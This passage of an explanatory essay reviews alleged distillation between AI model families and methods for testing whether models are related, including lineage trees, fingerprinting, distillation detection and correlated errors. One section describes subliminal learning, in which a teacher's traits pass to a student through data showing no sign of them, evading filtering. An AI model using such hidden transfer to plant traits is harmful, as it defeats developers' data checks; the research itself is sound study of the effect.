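- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating AI agents, and used them to help train a smaller model.

These are the best-documented cases of distillation from one family to another, though they are modest. A university that trains its own copy of Qwen does not change the Qwen that Alibaba releases. Only the second paper comes from the developer of the student models, and a research paper does not prove that the developer used the same data in a product.

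### Denials and doubts about the effect

China's government has responded more readily than the companies. The accused firms had not responded as of July 2026, according to the Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not reply to Reuters in November either. China's Ministry of Commerce first replied directly to the accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a statement translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and described distillation as widespread in both countries. In September, the ministry called the agencies' advisory groundless, according to Chen and Li's (2026) report in the state-run Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

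Several independent researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) have also raised doubts, pointing to the lack of evidence about Kimi K3. The agencies later wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train the model. In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert doubts this because the dates leave too little time for Fable 5 to have mattered.

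Lambert argues that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on a large model. But if each exchange ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected some 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in OLMo 3's set of example answers. Lambert accepts that this much could noticeably improve a model's post-training. However, the copied answers mostly serve as a starting point, and the long reinforcement learning that follows has to use the student model's own attempts. Lambert therefore doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in how good these models are, and expects it to matter less over time. The Zyphra researcher also thinks that the big gains come from reinforcement learning. A US official, by contrast, told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up.

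This argument is about how capable the students are, not what they write about. A few thousand stories would not improve a model's coding score but might still lead it to reuse one character, much as OLMo's small post-training sets seem to have led it to write about lighthouses. Lambert notes that some Chinese models say they are Claude, and attributes this to training on Claude's answers, including its written reasoning. No developer would choose that trait, and it does not improve performance, yet it remained after the rest of the training. A small gain in ability therefore does not imply that little content was transferred.

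### A diagram of the flows

A diagram can show each model family as a point and each allegation as an arrow from teacher to student. Step is StepFun's family and GLM is Z.AI's.

- Claude → DeepSeek, Kimi, MiniMax, Qwen, Step, GLM
- GPT → DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, Step, GLM
- Gemini → DeepSeek, Kimi, MiniMax
- Grok → DeepSeek, Kimi

Two families have a possible common source if an arrow joins them or if both receive an arrow from the same teacher. Sharing a student does not relate two teachers, because distillation passes nothing from student to teacher. The ten families form 45 pairs, and arrows join 16 of them. Another 15 are the pairs among the six Chinese families, which all have Claude as a teacher. For these 31 pairs, a researcher needs further evidence before treating the two families as independent.

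Of the other 14 pairs, six are between Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and eight match one of these with a Chinese family, such as Gemini with Qwen. The families in these pairs may still share web text or have undocumented links.

If the laboratory in the invented case used Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, six of the ten pairs of models would be connected. A religion that appeared in Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek might have spread from Claude to the other two. Agreement between Claude, GPT and Gemini would be harder to explain by such a spread.

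The diagram includes every allegation as if it were true. This is the right precaution for someone who wants to claim that two families are independent, though it would be unfair as a verdict on the companies. The arrows also have dates, so an experiment on older models may avoid some of these links. For example, anything Alibaba collected from Claude between April and June 2026 cannot have affected Qwen3, which came out in 2025. The arrows don't show how much the student model learned, so the diagram can identify pairs whose independence is doubtful but cannot measure how similar they are.

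### American developers as students

There is little public evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI trains on another's output. Anthropic says leading developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller ones, but that happens within a single model family. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their output to train competing models. However, only the companies can see the traffic to their own models, and their complaints so far have been about Chinese rivals. The fact that they haven't publicly accused one another is therefore weak evidence that they don't train on each other's output.

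The names that Brzozowski and Chung found offer some indirect evidence that Gemini did not learn heavily from Claude's stories and biographies. If it had, one might expect it to write about Elena Vasquez, but it writes about Aris Thorne instead. However, names change quickly even within a model family. Elena Vasquez appeared in 66% of one set of answers from Claude Sonnet 4 and in only 6% of those from Sonnet 4.6, less than a year later. A test based on this name would wrongly suggest that the two Claude models are unrelated, so different names do not establish that Claude and Gemini are unrelated.

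Smaller American developers, such as Zyphra and the maker of OLMo, train models that learn from other families. The name OLMo uses most, Elara, is also the first name of GPT's character Elara Voss. OLMo may have learned it from the ChatGPT conversations in its training data, although other chatbots use the name too.

Material can also pass back to Western models through open weights. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a Western laboratory's model, Inkling, that learned from Kimi, and points out that this was legal while the equivalent use of GPT or Claude was not. If the accusations against Moonshot are right, Inkling could have inherited something from Claude indirectly. Beijing has also accused American firms of training models on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). If two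 American model families used the same Chinese teacher, they would be connected even if they had never trained on each other's output.

### What the flows carry

Most of the reported requests were for code, tool use and reasoning. The archive religion depends on a taste for sacred records or a story about them, and we shouldn't assume that a model picks up such a taste by training on instructions for fixing a program.

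However, the agencies list creative writing among the things DeepSeek took, and the creation of images and characters among Alibaba's aims. They give no quantities, so these items show only that some of the traffic could carry themes. Agent transcripts also contain a lot of ordinary prose, in which a model explains its plans and keeps notes. In an agent society that relies on notes, a teacher model's record-keeping habits could be as important as its fiction.

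*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration that incidental content can pass from one developer's model to another's. It examined models that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained a little further) on false facts about five unrelated subjects, using documents written by Claude Sonnet. The students were one Gemma model, one Llama model and two Qwen models, with a separate copy of each trained for each subject. An invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, appeared in the outputs of all of them, as a baking researcher in one set and a chemist studying Roman concrete in another.

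| Subject of the training documents | Documents that name her | Outputs that name her |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a drug | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Comments in software code | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Abortion vote in Kansas | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

Nobody set out to teach the student models this name. Someone who saw only the outputs would find the same imaginary scientist in models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, and might conclude that language models in general tend to invent her. The documents show that most of her appearances across these model families came from a common source.

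These percentages do not describe ordinary conversation, however. Brzozowski and colleagues removed the chat format, started each text with nothing or with a single word such as "The", and exaggerated the effect of the fine-tuning. At each step they chose the next word using the score

score(w) = p_after(w) × [p_after(w) / p_before(w)]

where p_before and p_after are the word's probabilities before and after fine-tuning. (They also excluded very unlikely words, and rescaled the scores so that they added up to 1.) If fine-tuning raised a name from 1% to 5%, its score would be 0.05 × 5, or 0.25. A word that stayed at 5% would score only 0.05. The method reveals what a model has absorbed, including things that it might rarely mention to a user.

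For cake baking, only one fine-tuning document in 200 named Elena Rodriguez, yet she appeared in about half the outputs. The students may have already associated her with this kind of article, perhaps because they had seen similar model-written pages in pretraining, and fine-tuning may have brought the association out. In that case, part of the common source would be older than the fine-tuning documents. Either way, the rate in the outputs is a poor guide to how often the name occurred in the fine-tuning data.

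### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Elena Rodriguez appeared in the training documents, so a careful developer could have filtered her out. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which some traits pass from a teacher model to a student through data that contain no sign of them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises the work as showing that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from unrelated material such as number sequences. If this worked between any two models, filtering would not prevent it, and even traffic containing only code could transmit a teacher's preferences.

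But the effect depends on the student and the teacher sharing a base model. Later studies help explain why. Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to a small number of positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have predicted different words or numbers. Excluding those positions from training removed most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that telling a teacher to love a certain animal has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. This slightly changes everything the teacher writes, including its number sequences. A student trained on those sequences can reproduce the changes by learning a similar vector, which also makes it love the animal. The same internal change would have a different meaning, or none, in a model with different starting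 weights.

The same paper tested this with ten traits, four about animals and six about emotions. The researchers checked whether a trait's steering vector made a model better at predicting text written under that trait's influence. The vector helped most reliably when it came from the same model as the text, and less when it came from a different one. It also helped between two versions of OLMo 3. This is indirect evidence about families, because predicting text better is not the same as acquiring a trait, and the vectors still had some effect across models.

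As far as outsiders know, Claude and Kimi began from different weights. If they did, a preference for archives is unlikely to have passed from Claude to Kimi through code alone. It more probably passed through stories, notes or explanations in which it was visible, as the name Elena Rodriguez was. Hidden transfer is a greater risk when two supposedly separate families began as copies of the same open-weight model. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's bilingual model, for instance, began as Qwen2.5-72B. A laboratory might count it as a separate family from Qwen because it came from a different developer, but the two could share traits that no search of the training text would reveal.

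## Testing whether two models are related

Outsiders can test a model even when its developer discloses nothing about its training. Anyone can send prompts to a commercial model and collect the answers. Some services also return the probabilities behind the answers, and with an open-weight model a researcher can inspect the network itself. But three different relations can make two models look alike:

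- **Descent from the same weights:** one model began as a copy of the other, or both began as copies of a third.
- **Distillation:** one model trained on text that the other wrote.
- **Shared text:** both models trained on the same pages, though neither had any contact with the other.

Each of these could give two model families the same archive religion, so someone judging a replication should consider them all. Shared weights also create a risk of subliminal learning.

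### Models as populations

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method from population genetics. Biologists compare two populations by how often each variant of a gene, called an allele, occurs in them. PhyloLM treats a model as a population, the opening of a text (the context) as a gene, and the next token as an allele. A model that continues "She was the keeper of the" with "lighthouse" half the time is like a population in which half the individuals carry a certain allele.

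The method has six steps:

1. Choose the contexts. Yax and colleagues took lines from collections of mathematics and code and cut each one off after 20 to 100 characters. A good context leaves room for disagreement. "May the force be with" does not, since every model continues with "you".
2. Have each model continue each context many times. Yax and colleagues settled on 128 contexts and 32 samples of each, or 4,096 short queries per model.
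3. Keep only the first four characters of each continuation. Models divide words into tokens differently, and this rule stops the same word from counting as two alleles.
4. Calculate the similarity of each pair of models:

   S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √[ Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)² ]

Here P₁(a|g) is the share of model 1's continuations of context g that begin with a, and each sum runs over all contexts and all continuations. S is 0 if the models have no continuation in common and 1 if their shares are identical.
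5. Convert each similarity into a distance, D = −log S, and put the distances in a matrix.
6. Build a tree with neighbour joining, which repeatedly joins two models that are close to each other relative to their distances from the rest.

An invented example with two contexts and three models shows the calculation. Each model gives each of its two continuations half the time.

| Model | "She was the keeper of the" | "They gathered around the" |
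|---|---|---|
| A | lighthouse, archive | fire, table |
| B | lighthouse, archive | fire, altar |
| C | lighthouse, bees | piano, grave |

Every share is 0.5, so each continuation that two models have in common adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the top of the formula. The bottom is 1 for every pair because each model's four shares contribute 0.25 each. A and B have three continuations in common, so S = 0.75 and D = 0.29. C has only "lighthouse" in common with each of the others, so S = 0.25 and D = 1.39. The tree has three branches that meet at one point. Making the branches to A and B 0.14 long and the branch to C 1.24 long reproduces all three distances.

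Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. It correctly reconstructed the relations among five models derived from Mistral 7B, and the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear clusters. But the OPT, Pythia, Falcon and GPT-3 models, which come from different developers, were mixed together. They point out that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were each trained on a version of Common Crawl. If that explains the mixing, shared training text was enough to make the method group models from different developers together.

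The method is less reliable for the chat models that people use in agent societies. A chat service adds its own text around the prompt, so two models given the same prompt may be continuing different text. Yax and colleagues therefore drew a separate tree for those models.

### Closeness without direction

In the example, A and B could be close because B learned from A, because A learned from B, or because both learned from an untested fourth model. Swapping the two models in the formula leaves S unchanged, so more samples would not show which explanation is correct.

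Readers can easily mistake the tree for a family history. Neighbour joining produces a tree without a root, meaning that no point on it is marked as the oldest. Software can add a root, but when Yax and colleagues used contexts from code, the software put the root in the wrong place even though the branching was right. The algorithm also puts every model at the tip of a branch, so Mistral 7B appears beside the models that developers made from it rather than as their ancestor.

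With more information, it is sometimes possible to tell which of two related models came from the other. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this with fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on a task makes a model better at predicting examples of that task, and models later fine-tuned from it tend to keep the improvement. So if model B predicts examples of one task better than model A does, and the two are equal on the other tasks, B probably came from A. The method picked the right parent 74% of the time, against about 17% for guessing in a tree of seven models. But the researchers had the original model, a list of every task and the training examples. Nobody outside the companies has that information about Claude or Kimi, and the method covers fine-tuning from inherited weights, not distillation.

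### Shared text can look like shared weights

A tree also gives no scale for how closely two models are related. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) supplied one by measuring pairs of models whose relation was already documented. The researchers gave 32 open-weight models 250 short openings, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and recorded the 20 tokens each model ranked highest. The score for a pair is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either, averaged over the openings.

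| Relation between the two models | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 3 | 0.48 |
| One fine-tuned from the other | 3 | 0.39 |
| Same lineage, different size | 36 | 0.38 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.37 |
| No documented relation | 418 | 0.22 |

Models that had only their data in common scored higher than models that had inherited weights. The three highest-scoring pairs are all Pythia models, which also share a tokenizer and a training recipe, so Wu and colleagues checked models that other groups had trained on the same data. Those models, including one with a quite different internal design, were also much more alike than unrelated pairs. Knowing the same facts does not fully explain the similarity, because two Pythia models already resembled each other after 0.7% of their training, when they could answer almost none of the factual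 questions.

The fine-tuned models in the table had been heavily retrained. A lightly changed copy scores much higher. Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-following version reached 0.81, while no pair trained separately on identical data exceeded 0.51. A score of 0.8 is therefore good evidence of shared weights, but a score of 0.4 could mean several things. GPT-2 and OPT scored 0.4, although OpenAI and Meta trained them separately on overlapping web text. Wu and colleagues note more generally that if two training histories can produce the same behaviour, no score based only on behaviour can distinguish them.

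Wu and colleagues ran into a similar problem with distillation. They took several Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on answers from R1 and compared their first words with those of DeepSeek-V3, which is closely related to R1. As a group, these students did not stand out (p = 0.13), because ordinary Qwen models and another Chinese model, InternLM, agreed with V3 just as often. The teacher's effect became visible when they compared the student built on Llama with the original Llama model. The student agreed with V3 on 79% of the openings, and the original on only 69%.

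### Comparing a student with its earlier self

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a test. A student's teacher is hard to identify from the student alone because some teachers write prose that is easy for any model to predict. Suppose an earlier version of a student has an average loss per token, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, of 0.6 on answers by Llama and 1.3 on answers by R1. If the student now has losses of 0.6 and 0.9, it has become much better at predicting R1 but no better at predicting Llama. This suggests that R1 is the teacher, even though the student still predicts Llama's answers better.

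The earlier version is called the reference. It should come from the same lineage and, ideally, from before any contact with the candidate teachers. For each teacher T, the score is

score(T) = loss of the reference on T's answers − loss of the student on T's answers

In the invented example, Llama scores 0 and R1 scores 0.4. The tester collects every candidate's answers to a few hundred public questions, averages the scores and ranks the candidates. The questions do not have to be ones the student trained on.

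To test the method, Rawat and colleagues trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, each on one of three teachers' answers to mathematics questions. They kept the 19 students that had improved. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. Using the student's raw predictions without the reference did little better than chance when Llama was the teacher and never identified either of the other two. The method also picked R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven publicly released models. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

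Those results assume that one of the candidates was the teacher. An outsider usually has the harder task of determining whether there was a teacher at all. Rawat and colleagues conclude that there was one if the best candidate leads the runner-up by more than a threshold on two separate sets of questions. They then removed the true teacher from the list to see how often the test would wrongly pick another model.

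| True teacher | Students correctly flagged | False accusations, teacher used to set the threshold | False accusations, teacher new to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (public models) | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 | not tested |

The test was right in 63 of 76 trials when its threshold came from the same teachers, but in only 46 of 76 for a new teacher, where guessing would give about 38. These figures count each student and question set separately and consider only whether the lead passed the threshold. Teachers that write out long reasoning leave a strong trace, while Llama, which does not, leaves a faint one. When Rawat and colleagues hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, the method never identified R1. This is a serious limitation because several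 closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning.

### Three open cases

Rawat and colleagues then applied the ranking to three models whose teachers, if any, are unknown.

The clearest result concerns QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Its preview version came out in November 2024, R1 in January 2025 and the final version in March 2025. With the preview as reference, R1 ranked first by a wide margin on both sets of questions. Because the preview is close to the final version and R1 came out between the two, this is fairly good evidence that Alibaba trained the final version on R1's answers, or on text very like them.

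For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. Rawat and colleagues added a second test based on o1's habit of using unusual typographic characters. They replaced these characters with plain codes and measured how much worse a model then predicted the text. This gap was 0.057 to 0.073 for models known to have trained on o1, and 0.937 for R1. The size of the gap depends heavily on the reference model, however. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had a gap of 0.83 with one reference and 0.32 with another. R1's reference was a much smaller and older DeepSeek model, so part of its gap may reflect general progress since then.

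The third case, GPT-OSS, has no suitable earlier version, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, from 2019. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest. OpenAI may have trained GPT-OSS on R1's outputs, but it is equally possible that R1 and GPT-OSS are similar because both learned from OpenAI's o1. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, call this result highly uncertain and all three results preliminary.

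The method also needs the probabilities that the student and its reference assign to text they did not generate. Open-weight models provide these, so a researcher could test many Qwen and DeepSeek models as students. Claude and Gemini, whose weights are closed, can serve only as candidate teachers. The test therefore cannot determine whether the large American developers train on one another's output.

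### The shortage of unrelated models

Measuring how similar two models are requires a baseline for comparison. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) get this baseline from control models, which the tester knows are not the parent. They give the suspected child, the suspected parent and the controls the same random prompts, then count how often the suspected parent and each control produce the same next token as the child. They conclude that the suspected parent is the parent only if it matches the child significantly more often than every control does.

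On more than 600 small models, with 3,000 prompts each, 90–95% of the test's positive results were correct (its precision), and the test found 80–90% of the true parent-child pairs (its recall). With only four randomly chosen control models, precision fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on a more varied one. This is because a medical model, for example, will resemble another medical model more than it resembles four general ones, whether or not the two medical models are related.

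Bad controls can also hide a relation. If the controls descend from the suspected parent or trained on very similar data, they also match the child often, so the true parent doesn't stand out. This is a problem for the families in the archive experiment. Someone testing whether Kimi derives from Qwen might use DeepSeek and MiniMax as controls, but Anthropic and the US agencies allege that all four trained on Claude.

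Nikolić and colleagues need controls that are not ancestors, which is a weaker condition than independence. One of their suggested controls for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B is Llama-3.2-3B, from the same series. That may be acceptable for their purpose, which is to check whether somebody has broken a licence. Someone testing for any common source also needs controls with no shared data, and there may be none among the leading families. Rawat and colleagues chose their supposedly clean pairs partly by assuming that legal restrictions keep American companies from distilling one another's models.

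What counts as an error also differs between the two purposes. Nikolić and colleagues found that precision fell as they added prompts, because the test began to detect real but weaker similarities between models that were not parent and child. Those detections are false alarms in a licence dispute, but they may reflect the common sources that matter to someone judging a replication.

### What the newer fingerprints detect

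Descent from the same weights is the easiest relation to establish if both models' weights are public. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply together the matrices in each block of a network, subtract a pattern that all trained networks of this kind share, and compare what remains. On two small benchmarks, this method separated altered copies from independent models and distilled students without error. It also correctly sorted ten public models into three descendants of LLaMA-2 and seven independent models of the same design. The two models must have the same number and width of layers, and the comparison does not show which came first.

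*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes a way to identify a distilled model's teacher using only current text, without an earlier version of the student. It picked the documented teacher for every model examined that descended from students of R1, even after other groups had trained those models further. The method in *Watermark Basins* (2026) requires a teacher whose text contains a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark. It detected between 96% and 100% of the students of each teacher tested, but it cannot work if the teacher had no watermark when the student's developer collected the data.

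*Forty Questions* (2026) mainly addresses a simpler question than whether two models are related, namely which model is answering. Its method used forty one-word answers to identify the correct model out of 94, and succeeded 92.5% of the time. In a check of 96 services, 92 appeared to be running the model they advertised and one had substituted a different model. A laboratory that swaps five models into its agent society through outside services could use such a check to confirm that it has five different models.

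### Trees built from overused words

A popular kind of tree groups models by the words they overuse. *Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry* (Breunig, 2025) describes a tool by Sam Paech, who maintains a creative writing benchmark. The tool collects stories from each model, profiles the words and phrases that are unusually frequent, and feeds the profiles to software that biologists use to build family trees. In May 2025, a new version of DeepSeek-R1 appeared near Google's models in the tree, whereas the previous version had appeared near OpenAI's. Paech inferred that DeepSeek had probably switched to Gemini as its source of synthetic data.

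The shift is better evidence than the tree, because it compares a model with its own predecessor. It is also consistent with the US agencies' later allegation that DeepSeek distilled Gemini. Still, DeepSeek could have bought the data from a vendor, or changed its training in a way that happened to favour the same words. Juzek and colleagues found that post-training pushed models from several developers towards some of the same vocabulary, so shared vocabulary is weak evidence that one model was trained on another's output.

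These trees are also a poor way to explain the archive religion, because they group models that write similar stories. If two families share a branch and produce similar myths, the branch doesn't explain the myths, since the shared branch and the myths both result from the same writing habits.

### Models that name another company as their maker

In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) questioned 27 models about their identity and found that seven gave a false one. They attributed this to hallucination rather than copying, although many people take a model's claim that a rival company made it as evidence of copying. If a developer does not teach a model what it is, the model falls back on names that are common in its training text. Their evidence was that the confused models had clearly different patterns of output, measured by features such as the frequency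 of nouns and verbs.

That is good evidence against the crudest kind of copying, in which a company puts its own name on somebody else's model, but it does not rule out distillation. A model could train on thousands of ChatGPT answers, including a few that begin "As a model made by OpenAI", and still write differently from ChatGPT overall. Hallucination isn't really an alternative explanation to a common source, because the false name has to come from somewhere.

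*Just Ask* (2026), a newer study, found almost the same rate, with false identities in 11 of 41 models (26.8%). Five claimed to come from OpenAI, four from Anthropic and four from DeepSeek, with some models naming more than one company. The two studies used different models and questions, so their agreement does not show that the rate has stayed constant. *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts designed to confuse models, also found that most false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

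One model in *Just Ask* that named OpenAI came from the Allen Institute, which is known to have trained OLMo 3 on ChatGPT conversations, so in that case the answer points to a real source. But a model may also name a famous company because such companies appear more often in ordinary web text, or because a leading question produced a false answer. According to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were more easily confused about whether they were Claude than about whether they were each other. Four reasoning models named the right family in 314 of 320 trials.

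A model that gives its own name is even less informative. iFlytek's Spark once appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it, but by the time of Li and colleagues' study it answered every question about its identity with its own name. A developer can teach a model its name with little training, which removes the clue but leaves whatever else the model learned from a rival.

### Reading a result

A positive result supports only the least specific relation that could have produced it. If two models' outputs are more alike than those of well-chosen controls, the models probably share a source, which may just be web text. If a model's outputs have moved closer to one teacher's since an earlier version, this suggests that the developer used that teacher's text or text much like it, perhaps from another student of the same teacher. Matching weights establish common ancestry. None of these results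 shows that a particular theme was passed on through the relation.

How much a negative result means depends on how often the test misses. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a student did or did not train on a certain teacher, and the test by Rawat and colleagues finds nothing. For a teacher like Llama, the test missed six of seven real students and made no false accusations when it had seen the teacher before. The probability of distillation therefore falls only from 50% to

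(6/7) / (6/7 + 1) ≈ 46%

It falls to about 13% for a teacher like R1, where the test missed one of the seven students. Both figures are rough because each is based on only seven students.

Even the lower figure covers only one route from one teacher. The student may have learned from a model that was not on the list, or before the reference version existed. Its developer may have used a rival's model only to score answers. If researchers could rule out all distillation and shared weights, two families could still have been trained on the same books and web pages, as OPT and Pythia partly were.

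## Measuring how alike the families are

Researchers can measure how much the outputs of two model families agree even when nobody can establish how the families are related. Any claim about agent societies needs this measurement as a baseline, because if models from five developers already write alike when each works alone, we should expect their societies to resemble one another to some extent, whatever the interaction adds.

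### Shared mistakes and shared right answers

Two models can agree simply because both are right. Suppose two unrelated models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Both will be right on 81% of the questions, and they will pick the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so they will agree a little over 81% of the time, almost entirely because both are right. Shared mistakes are better evidence of similarity. On the questions that both get wrong, unrelated models that guess among the three wrong options would pick the same one a third of the time. If two models match much more often than that, something other than the truth is making them agree.

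*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random agreement is lower on HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models on HuggingFace agreed more often than they would have by guessing at random, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

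Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models were associated with higher agreement. Having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture, which they could check only on HuggingFace, added 7.6. Accuracy mattered far more than the developer on Helm, where agreement was about 13.5 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

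Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging. But as models improve, the questions they still get wrong are increasingly those with a misleading option or a mistake in the answer key, and two good models would give the same "wrong" answer to these without any link between them. A random-guessing baseline also assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, which they rarely are, so part of the agreement above that baseline comes from the questions rather than the models.

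As with a shared wrong answer, the truth cannot explain why five families arrive at the archive religion, because no fact about the world makes a sacred archive the correct thing to believe in. The shared prompt might still explain it, just as a badly worded exam question can lead unrelated students to the same mistake.

### Forecasts and verdicts

Leaderboards mix hundreds of models, many of them small. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared just three, from the families that people most often treat as independent. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of a "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which already had a known outcome. The error is

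e = p − o

where p is the forecast and o is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.822 for GPT and Claude, 0.748 for GPT and Gemini, and 0.742 for Claude and Gemini, with a mean of 0.771. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the mean. For comparison, Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, taken from earlier research.

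The comparison probably overstates how alike the models are. Each pair of errors subtracts the same outcome, which builds in a correlation. Imagine two forecasters who know nothing and choose numbers independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, for questions of which half turn out yes. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.04, so their errors correlate at

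0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

This is higher than anything Spiro found, although the two forecasters have nothing in common. A fairer test would compute the correlation separately for the questions that came out yes and those that came out no, so that the outcome is constant within each group. It would also have people forecast the same 568 questions individually. The study shows that the three families tend to be wrong together, but 0.771 does not measure how much training they share.

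Spiro also compared the models' errors on each topic with those of the Metaculus community. Before the release of ChatGPT, the community overestimated technology questions by 0.250 on average, and the models by 0.249. Across five topics, the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.87 (p = 0.053). Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from human writing. Human writing would then be a common source of bias for all three families, but five topics are too few to establish this.

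Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used newer models and a measure without the built-in correlation. They asked models to judge which of two answers was better, and recorded only whether each verdict matched a trusted label. If the judges' errors were independent, the correlation between them would be about zero. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on 400 pairs of answers, and their errors correlated at 0.56. Five small open-weight judges were right only 66% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.20.

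Changing the developer made no visible difference among the leading models. When Hossain and colleagues added three Gemini models, the correlation averaged 0.42 for pairs from different developers and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open-weight one, it was 0.07. This suggests that a weaker model used in a replication may differ more from Claude than GPT does, at least in its verdicts, though this may be partly because it makes more careless mistakes.

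Mistakes in the labels could account for some of the 0.56. Suppose that 3% of the labels are wrong and that accurate judges otherwise err independently on 5% of the pairs. Each judge would then appear right about 92% of the time, and their errors would correlate at about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping labels at random had little effect, but they tested this with the less accurate judges, whose own mistakes outnumber those in the labels.

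Errors about culture can be just as similar. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) describes a test of four models on 300 of the world's writing systems. It compares how much each model overstates how common certain features are, such as signs that stand for sounds. The rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.855 to 0.952. Writing systems are closer to the material of myths than forecasting questions are, though the models were recalling facts about scripts, not inventing anything.

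### Writing without a right answer

Stories and metaphors have no answer key, so researchers usually compare their meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

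In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used this measure on more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. They collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real users' messages. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a Qwen model and 0.81 with GPT-4o. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models gave 1,250 answers that fell into two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one model if every model had its own style.

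These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers to the same requests would be. Jiang and colleagues note that answers to randomly chosen requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but that mostly reflects the difference between the requests. Any two answers to "write a metaphor about time" share a subject.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, supplied a human baseline. They used 390 prompts in 13 languages, each of which about three volunteers had already answered, and collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open-weight models. With the embedding model that Jiang and colleagues had used, the average similarities were:

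- two answers from the same model: 0.857
- answers from two different models: 0.750
- answers from two different people: 0.657

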